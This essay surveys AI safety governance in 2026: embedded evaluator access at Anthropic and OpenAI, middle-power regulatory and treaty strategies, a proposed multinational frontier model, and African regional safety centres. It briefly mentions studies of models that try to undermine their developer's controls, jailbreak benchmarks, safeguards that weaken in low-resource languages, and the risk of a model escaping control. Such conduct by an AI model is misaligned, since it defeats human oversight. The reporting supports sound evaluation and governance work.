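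Before embedded evaluation, outside reviewers mostly saw what a company chose to send them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role, in which evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could then look for evidence that nobody thought to send them and check whether the company is keeping its promises.

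Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-person METR team this kind of access. The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. These terms are better than early accounts of the negotiations suggested. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

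OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations, each with a defined task listed in the table.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; access similar to that of internal risk assessors; no company veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
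| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement | Sets its own priorities within the selected run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
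| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's programme gives assessors valuable material, including unreleased models, training data and records from its monitoring systems, but it falls short of what Altman promised. An employee can talk to colleagues and follow up a remark that sounds odd. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all.

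Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits as essential. Readers will know where evidence is missing, though they may not learn what it would have shown.

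*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, accuses it of quietly withdrawing the pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. If it does, the present terms may be a cautious start. So far, OpenAI has delivered a set of limited studies, while Anthropic has given one evaluator something close to what it promised.

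Even full access may achieve little with so few people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people at a frontier developer could spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may have little effect if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

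More money is coming, but much of it is from the industry. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In the statement that Gardels reproduces, the scientists proposed much more money, through independent funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

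Developers also choose their evaluators, and the pool is so small that METR appears at both companies and in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it. This independence is hard to maintain in a small field. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

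A government could require access and choose the examiners itself. In their statement, the scientists ask states to mandate independent audits before release, with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices. A national institute could carry out such audits or supervise the non-profits that do. As long as access remains voluntary, a developer can narrow it, just as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

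## What countries without frontier developers should aim for

A government needs some power over a company to order it to admit examiners, and most governments have little power over the frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies places that have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. Many of these are middle powers, meaning countries or blocs outside the United States and China with enough wealth, market size or expertise to matter in AI policy. The study includes the United Kingdom even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American.

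People who advise middle powers disagree about what these countries should aim for. Some want them to use their markets, diplomacy and factories to change how American and Chinese companies build AI. Others want them to prepare their own societies for models they can't control, or to build a frontier model together. A national safety centre would need different staff and powers for each of these aims.

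### Influence through markets, treaties and chips

Influencing developers is attractive because a change made during training protects everyone who later uses the model. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to do this from outside. It sets duties for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter duties for those that carry "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion), though its developer can argue for an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them by attacking them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office.

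Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is not yet clear whether it would use them against a large American company if the US government objected.

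European rules can change the models sold elsewhere when changing the model everywhere costs less than keeping a separate European version. Suppose a rule requires a change in training that costs a developer $50 million, while a separate version would cost $200 million. If the developer earns $1 billion a year in Europe, it will make the change once and sell the same model everywhere. This spread of EU standards is called the Brussels effect. But if the rule only requires a longer risk report, the developer can write one for Europe and change nothing elsewhere.

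Christoph, whose 2026 argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, expects most AI rules to work like the risk report, letting a company keep the same model and vary the paperwork between countries. The EU's data-protection law, by contrast, made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, so they had little reason to run a laxer system elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already works this way. Its safety measures apply to the model, so a company that signs will find it cheaper to follow the Code worldwide.

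The Code is the most detailed guide to the Act's duties, and it covers risks such as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. But it binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone. Developers can also do the required testing themselves. So Europe can make a developer test its model, but the rules don't yet provide the independent examiner that the scientists quoted by Gardels wanted.

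Treaties could reach further than market rules but have achieved little so far. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, but it creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign by researchers and civil society groups, asked governments to agree on verifiable bans by the end of 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, have jointly called for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the statement, but the United Kingdom did not.

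Britain has a plan of its own. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
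- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Any compact would therefore need the agreement of the two governments whose companies it would constrain. President Trump has already dismissed international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

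Chips could give some middle powers a more forceful kind of influence. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors that developers use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. If either cut off supplies, developers would struggle to expand their computing capacity. But Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on American military protection, and their companies would lose some of their best customers.

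### Leicht's case for working at home

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier development. He says their attempts fail, damage their reputation and use up people and money that could do more good elsewhere.

Leicht calls the AI Act unpopular, slow and often delayed, but he thinks these weaknesses apply least to its rules for general-purpose models, and he considers the Code's safety chapter very effective. He doubts that the rules could be enforced if they became a real burden, because he expects developers to enlist the American government and use their own economic weight to get around them. He also questions whether Europe's transparency rules add enough to SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier developers, to justify the effort that went into them.

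Leicht has less hope for treaties, because the United Nations can't impose anything on a major power that refuses. Two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have described what it might take to make such a power comply, including a threat by middle powers to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht praises them for being honest about how much force the strategy needs. But he thinks governments would never agree to the plan, because each country in the coalition would gain a lot by abandoning it.

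Leicht expects outside influence to weaken further. He thinks foreign regulation works best while few politicians are paying attention, because mid-level officials can agree on technical rules and companies build their procedures around them before anyone objects. AI is now too prominent for that, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that affect its technology companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming.

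Safety advocates' reputations suffer both in the United States, where opponents can accuse them of importing European regulation, and in middle powers, where they ask governments to use their limited influence over Washington for the benefit of the whole world. Leicht gives the example of European plans to build more computing capacity and frontier models, which many safety advocates have been reluctant to support because the plans might add another competitor to the AI race. Leicht thinks the plans may be bad economics, but that a government will distrust advisers who oppose them for the sake of a global cause.

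Advocates with a poor reputation also lose influence over decisions where their expertise would help. Leicht thinks they can't simply do both kinds of work, mainly because of this and the shortage of capable people and funding. He says some organisations have quietly turned to national strategy but avoid being linked to the rest of the safety movement.

Leicht's alternative begins with misuse. Criminals will see rich countries with unprepared governments as good targets for fraud, blackmail and terrorism. An American government worried about misuse might regulate the models, but a European government that can't regulate them would have to pay for defences. Leicht wants governments to speed up the development of protective technology, and sees Europe's rearmament as an opportunity to do so.

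Leicht is also worried about poverty. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money, whereas a middle power may lose the jobs and have nobody to tax. He regards an annual growth gap of 3 percentage points as tolerable and one of 10 points or more as a threat to a country's existence. After a decade, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be about a third larger than one that started at the same size and stood still, while one growing at 10 per cent would be 2.6 times as large.

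A country in that position might do something desperate. Leicht mentions wars started by governments that believe a temporary advantage is slipping away, and chip-producing countries that try to halt AI development even though this would do them enormous harm. He argues that helping middle powers plan for AI would reduce these dangers, even if it made their governments less interested in safety regulation. He allows that a stronger middle power could later influence frontier development.

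Recent cyber-attacks give some support to his concern about misuse. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He gave no breakdown, and some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Countries can also cooperate on defence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

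### How well his premises hold up

Leicht's claim that outside rules fail is a prediction about political will. He and Iradukunda agree that the Code is a serious safety instrument, and they could both be right if Europe has written good rules that it won't dare to enforce. South Korea is a useful test because it depends on the United States for its defence and has still passed a binding law on general-purpose models. Its special duties for the largest models are cautious, though. They start at 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and apply only if the model is also state of the art and meets a severity test. Korea shows that an American ally can pass such a law, but it doesn't show that the ally would enforce it against an American company.

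Leicht thinks public attention makes foreign influence harder, whereas Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If so, today's failed negotiations could still produce a text that governments use after a disaster. Supporters of the Red Lines campaign make the same argument, and Leicht answers that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. A crisis could just as easily make governments more protective of their own companies.

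Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, wants countries to reach an agreement on AI before a disaster happens. In The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026), she points out that countries agreed on nuclear safety only after Hiroshima and says that they must not wait for an AI equivalent. But her example also supports those who expect governments to act only after a disaster.

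The evidence on reputation is mixed. If middle-power leaders were as tired of global causes as Leicht suggests, 20 of them would probably not have signed a statement on frontier models, and Burnham would not have made AI the main goal of his G20 year. But signing a statement commits leaders to little, and Chatham House describes this one as just a call to action. Trump said in September that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. His position rules out American regulation as well as European, so it's hard to blame it on anything safety advocates did in Brussels.

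Britain also seems to be pursuing both influence abroad and resilience at home. Besides the G20 plan, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October 2026 that the government would strengthen its cyber defences and consider a law on reporting serious AI incidents. Such a law could warn hospitals about a fault and put pressure on the developer to fix it. But a large state can pursue both goals more easily than the small movement Leicht writes about. He doesn't estimate how many people work on each, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

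Schwab and colleagues also answer Leicht by arguing that middle powers have already followed his advice. Most of the rules they found apply to people who buy, deploy or supervise AI, and few apply to the companies that build it.

### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

The study covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills relevant to general-purpose AI. They split each document into provisions and recorded who had to do what, and with what legal force. The four measures they looked for were assessment of large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions with some way of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents.

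They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. The number of documents says little about how much a government can compel anyone to do, as these four cases show:

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions | Main approach |
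|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 | Guidance, with binding rules only in online-safety and criminal law |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | Ministry guidance and government purchasing |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 | Rules for online platforms, cybersecurity and banking |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | A general AI law and a decree under it |

None of Britain's 12 binding provisions places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Across the sample, 136 provisions concern testing, but only six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's Framework Act, although the study's abstract mentions only the EU. Under 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation responsible for the AI can do the testing itself.

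Ninety prohibitions cover a use of AI, such as making a particular kind of fake image, while 24 cover a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before release but can punish a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

Guidance can have strong influence even when its legal form is weak. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. Financial supervisors can act quickly because they already know the firms and have power over them. Of the 55 recommendations in the sample that an authority can enforce, 15 come from four documents on finance. But the supervisors' rules were written for older problems, so a bank may not have to report an AI failure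 to anyone if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

The study supports part of Leicht's argument. Governments outside the United States and China mostly regulate how people use AI, and apart from the EU and South Korea they have put little legal pressure on developers. But a rule requiring a bank to check its AI supplier is only a small part of the resilience he wants, and it does nothing about lost jobs or tax revenue. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where much of the spending on protection would appear. It therefore can't show that middle powers have prepared for the harms Leicht describes.

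Schwab and colleagues point out other limits. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the figures don't represent all middle powers. They also based their categories partly on the EU's law, which helps the EU score well. A count of provisions shows where governments have written a lot, but it doesn't measure compliance.

### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China can reach the frontier. It proposes that middle powers pool their computing power, researchers and data in a joint project modelled partly on the scientific laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose 29 contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

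A country without its own frontier model arguably faces two bad options. It can depend on foreign models, whose owners might copy its data, raise prices or cut off service, or it can use less AI and fall behind. The danger of being cut off became more concrete in 2026. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the United States temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, apparently at the White House's sole discretion.

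The contributors don't think existing alternatives solve this. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and governments may block their release once the models become dangerous enough. A national champion (one country's own AI company) would duplicate equipment its neighbours are buying and would probably still fall short.

Pooling makes sense because of how the costs work. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same for one country or for twenty. Abecassis and colleagues project training and equipment costs by extending past growth rates:

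largest training run in 2028 = $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

largest computing cluster in 2028 = $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

A group of rich countries could afford this. The memo puts EU commitments for AI computing at more than €20 billion, including five planned centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. But its notes say the cost figures are unreliable and cite much higher forecasts, including one of hundreds of billions of dollars for a cluster in 2028. A leading developer also pays for failed experiments and may carry out several large training runs a year.

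The group would start a long way behind. In the October 2025 data the memo uses, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly 14 times as much as the rest of the G7 combined. The contributors argue that clever design can make up for a smaller budget, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral is a doubtful example, because Schwab and colleagues estimate that it has trained no model above 10^26 calculations, their threshold for the frontier.

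The memo's case on talent is also weaker than its headline figure suggests. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left for America long ago and may not want to return, and being widely cited is different from knowing how to train a frontier model. Some might come for good pay and a project they admired, but the memo gives no evidence of how many.

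The memo assumes continued access to chips sold mostly by American companies, so even a successful project would remain partly dependent on them. The memo argues that the investment would be worthwhile even if the project never reached the frontier, since members would gain data, infrastructure and trained people. Those benefits are plausible, but cheaper programmes could provide many of them.

The project has one clear safety advantage, which is that researchers in the member countries could study a large model throughout its training, with access to checkpoints that developers usually keep to themselves. But it would also add another competitor at the frontier, and its owners would want results for their money. Governments that had spent billions on a model might judge it as leniently as a company would. The contributors expect a responsible public project to encourage better behaviour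 elsewhere, but they don't settle whether it would license its models or release them openly. The choice matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

### What each strategy asks of a national centre

A centre that supports market rules or treaties has to produce evidence that can survive a challenge from a developer's lawyers, so its testers must be able to say what counts as failing. Most of the testing provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study name a kind of test without giving a pass mark, and only two documents mention uplift studies. AISI has been asked to help fill this gap, and 10 Downing Street says it will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss.

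The centre also needs access to the newest closed models and a way of turning its findings into action. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. A French or German centre could pass its results to the AI Office, which already buys outside help, including advice from METR on loss-of-control risks. A centre in Canada or Japan would have to persuade its government to create similar powers or rely on the developer's goodwill.

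If middle powers built a model together, their centres would have to examine a project that their own governments were paying for. The centres would need a separate budget, a right to publish and the authority to delay training or release. Their staff would need the skills to assess a frontier model from the inside, so the centres would compete with the project for the same few people. They would also need strong security, because anyone who stole the model's parameters could run it without its safeguards.

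A centre that works on resilience can test the products that local banks and hospitals already use. It needs the trust of regulators who can make firms respond, as well as reports of what goes wrong. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample whose job was to combine incident reports from different developers and users. If the same fault appeared in five companies' models, each company might report only its own case, and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

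Collecting and comparing those reports would be a sensible first task for a national centre in most middle powers. It requires no frontier model and no agreement from Washington or Beijing, and it would still be useful if the government later decided to regulate developers or join a shared project. Countries with a large market or an essential place in the chip supply chain have reason to attempt more.

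## The case for regional centres with their own view of risk

A centre that collects incident reports must first decide what counts as an incident. If a credit-scoring system rejects market traders because they have no payslips, nothing has crashed and nobody has misused the model, so the lender may see nothing to report. Researchers in Africa, Latin America and India argue that a safety agenda written in a few rich countries leaves out such harms, and they want centres that decide for themselves what to study.

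In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on the institutions that use the system and the people its decisions affect. An automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal is dangerous even if its model scored well in the laboratory. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, thinks model risks deserve serious attention but objects that the existing institutes test for little else.

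The case for regional centres combines three claims: that global risks reach these countries, whose defences are weaker; that models and safeguards work less well in their languages and conditions; and that people excluded from defining safety won't trust or apply the results. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Weaker defences

Orembo argues that most safety rules assume working courts, a strong data-protection authority, reliable electricity and a press that can expose failures. If a developer publishes a worrying report in a country with these institutions, a journalist may investigate and a regulator may act, but the report may change nothing in a country without them.

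The best available figures come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which surveyed 138 countries on 19 topics using evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability, and that Africa had the lowest average score on this topic. The index looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. Only Kenya had all three. A country with a single non-profit project could count as active, so the figure of 11 may overstate how much governments are doing. The data are also old, and they measure preparation, so they can't show that unprepared countries suffer more harm.

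Many African countries have basic digital laws, but the continent is weaker at testing AI systems. iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026) reports that about 45 African countries have data-protection laws and 39 have a working authority, up from fewer than 10 in 2015. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent, which also has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers.

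The evidence of harm itself consists mostly of individual cases. Segun and colleagues describe AI-altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for trying to influence an election in Ghana, and Ghanaian fraudsters who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams. Richer countries have such cases too, and nobody has compared the two groups. Kenya counted about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but that total gives little indication of how many attacks succeeded or involved AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in July 2026 that the risks fall disproportionately on poorer regions, partly because they depend on foreign technology. This expert judgement is plausible, but it doesn't quantify the difference.

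### Languages and local conditions

A model learns from examples to refuse dangerous requests, and developers have far more examples in English than in Hausa or Guaraní. Research on multilingual safety generally finds that safeguards weaken in languages with little training text and in messages that mix languages. Fixes made in English often don't work in other languages. A model that refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests in English and 80 of 100 in Hausa would help with ten times as many in Hausa.

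Brazilian researchers at AKCIT and the Federal University of Goiás have built one of the few regional tests of safeguards. Their benchmark, MiJaBench, attacks models with harmful prompts in English and Portuguese that target different minority groups. A model's refusal rate can change sharply depending only on which group the prompt targets. A developer that looked at the average would miss this. The main comparison is between targeted groups, though, so the finding doesn't establish that Portuguese speakers get weaker protection than English speakers.

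The clearest numbers come from a 2018 study of a different technology, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong for 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women. That gap may not apply to today's language models, but it shows that an impressive average can hide a much higher error rate for one group.

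Some local failures are hard to notice from outside. According to Orembo, the UN panel highlighted machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides and confused categories of disease. A tester needs to know both the language and some medicine to catch such mistakes. A Nigerian developer of tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin speakers reports that models trained on Western text often misread how West Africans express mental distress. That is one practitioner's experience, but a hospital could test the claim.

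African researchers who have written guidance on testing with few resources think African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to produce kinds of misalignment unique to the continent, because models used there encounter situations unlike their training. Jonathan Shock, who directs AI work at the University of Cape Town (UCT), has similarly said that tools developed with Africa's diverse data may prove more robust globally (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*).

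If they are right, developers have a selfish reason to want regional tests, but a developer or a foreign institute could also find the same faults by hiring enough local speakers. National institutes have already run some multilingual tests together. The regional centre's advantage would be that it knows which situations to test and is free to publish the results.

Testing of this kind is fairly cheap. To estimate a refusal rate of around 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs roughly:

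1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 prompts

For 25 languages, that comes to about 9,600 prompts for one type of harm. Native speakers would have to write or check the prompts and judge many of the answers. This is a lot of work, but it doesn't need a large computing cluster. The African guidance recommends open software, shared methods and a staged process. These would let a small team save its expensive tests for the models that need them.

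### Trust in results from elsewhere

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's representative asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Governments clearly resent being left out, but there is very little evidence on whether they would therefore ignore a sound test result from London.

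The most relevant survey covered people's understanding of AI rather than whose tests they would trust. The Global Center on AI Governance, an African research organisation, added questions about AI to a nationally representative survey of South Africans aged 16 and over (*Annual Report 2025/2026*, 2026). In 3,095 interviews, around two-thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what the term "AI" refers to. People who barely know the term probably have no opinion about who should test the systems, so the trust claim makes more sense for regulators, doctors and civil servants, who would have to use the test results.

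Researchers could test directly whether local scientists' involvement makes officials more willing to act on findings about a model. They could give officials in several countries the same findings about the same model, tell a random half that local scientists had taken part, and compare the two groups' willingness to act. Neither the South African survey nor the African agenda includes a test like this.

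Some anecdotes support the claim. Between late 2022 and early 2023, professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, discrediting a major donor to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work. These experts may have distrusted the funders more than the foreign origin of the ideas. If so, a local centre with the same funders would face the same distrust.

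### The African agenda of August 2025

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is the fullest statement of the regional case. Its 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, use the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. They list their own concerns under these categories.

Segun and colleagues count governments as well as criminals among the malicious users of AI. Ugandan police credited facial-recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the state would use the cameras against its opponents. Segun and colleagues also worry about foreign companies owning the infrastructure. Huawei planned to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya with the company G42. A government that depends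 on a foreign provider for cloud services has little leverage over that provider on safety.

The malfunctions Segun and colleagues describe include a diagnostic tool that stops working in a power cut, and lending software that repeats the exclusion of Black women found in old loan records. Among the systemic risks, they emphasise job losses because several African countries have tried to develop by taking on outsourced office work. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to its outsourcing association. If a European company replaces a Nairobi call centre with an AI agent, Kenya loses the call centre's income. They also count electronic waste as a systemic risk, since demand for new AI hardware adds to the old equipment that ends up in places like the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra.

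The agenda covers so many topics that it is hard to use as a work plan. Segun and colleagues don't rank the risks by likelihood or scale, so the agenda wouldn't help a new institute choose between working on election deepfakes and discarded servers. Loss of control appears in one heading, but the text beneath it is about autonomous weapons, mercenaries and armed groups that might capture military technology. The agenda barely discusses the risk of a model escaping its own developer's control, which worries many frontier researchers most.

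The action plan has five parts:

- Base AI governance on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for affected communities.
- Found an African AI safety institute.
- Teach people about AI through free online courses, school lessons and media campaigns.
- Build an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
- Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

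The proposed institute would test models built in Africa, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would set up local teams for particular problems, such as disinformation, and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Segun and colleagues don't name a host country, give a budget or explain how the institute would get access to closed models before release. The institute could begin without that access, because many of the harms they describe come from products already on sale and from open-weight models.

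The early-warning system would scan social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and inflammatory stories, including those in languages that companies rarely monitor, such as Oromo. This could save lives in a country close to ethnic violence, but it could also give a repressive government a very good tool for finding its critics. Segun and colleagues note that Nigeria's government wanted backend access to Twitter to delete posts it disliked, yet they list the authorities among the system's users. Before anyone builds it, someone has to decide who may see the alerts and who can challenge them.

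The one task of the forum that could give African states some influence over foreign companies is helping them negotiate together for better terms and safeguards. The African Union's 2024 strategy had already called for an annual conference, so the forum has the strongest political support of any part of the plan.

### What has followed in Africa

The continental institute doesn't exist yet. Almost a year after the agenda came out, Orembo was still calling for one under the African Union, arguing that 54 very different countries can't each build a sophisticated testing body. Kenya has joined the International Network and set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision, but she says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

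The most direct successor is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025. Shock leads it with Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive and second author of the agenda. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* describes plans for two honours courses, workshops on red-teaming, a curriculum in AI diplomacy for African policymakers and a way for communities to report harms. The Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers and influence on policy in at least two countries, which look like targets because the three-year project is still young.

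The Hub's clearest work so far concerns harm to women and girls, such as fake sexual images. Its staff meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a register, so that others can track harms and spot gaps in policy. By August 2026 the UCT AI Initiative had also recruited for a master's fellowship in mapping harms, and it had a part in a separate Cape Town research fellowship on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists several international safety funders for the research fellowship. A register that starts from what victims report is a good answer to Orembo's complaint, though it is not yet clear whether a regulator or developer will change anything because of it.

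The ILINA Program has contributed analysis of Africa's role in frontier AI safety. In 2024 it published a critique in which G. Chege asked whether the African Union's strategy contained concrete safety proposals or hype. Segun and colleagues draw on this critique when they say the strategy puts too little emphasis on technical measures. Cecil Abungu of ILINA helped write the agenda and an earlier paper on why countries in the global South should care about highly capable AI. ILINA therefore brings to the African debate some of the concerns about advanced systems that the agenda mostly leaves out.

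On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa opened a centre in Eswatini to train auditors, regulators and technical staff. The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes the centre's testing laboratory as a proposal. The centre may still be useful soon, because standards officers already inspect products and could add AI to that work.

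Governments have moved less steadily. Kenya's proposed AI law would create a commissioner for AI, and the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, warns that the office will need proper funding from its first day. Zimbabwe's new strategy describes several institutions, none of which was operating by May 2026. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April after readers found references that an AI system had made up. The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency have proposed a $200 million fund for African AI governance over five years. That is $40 million a year, or about $740,000 for each of the continent's 54 countries, which is another argument for pooling the technical work.

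### India and Latin America

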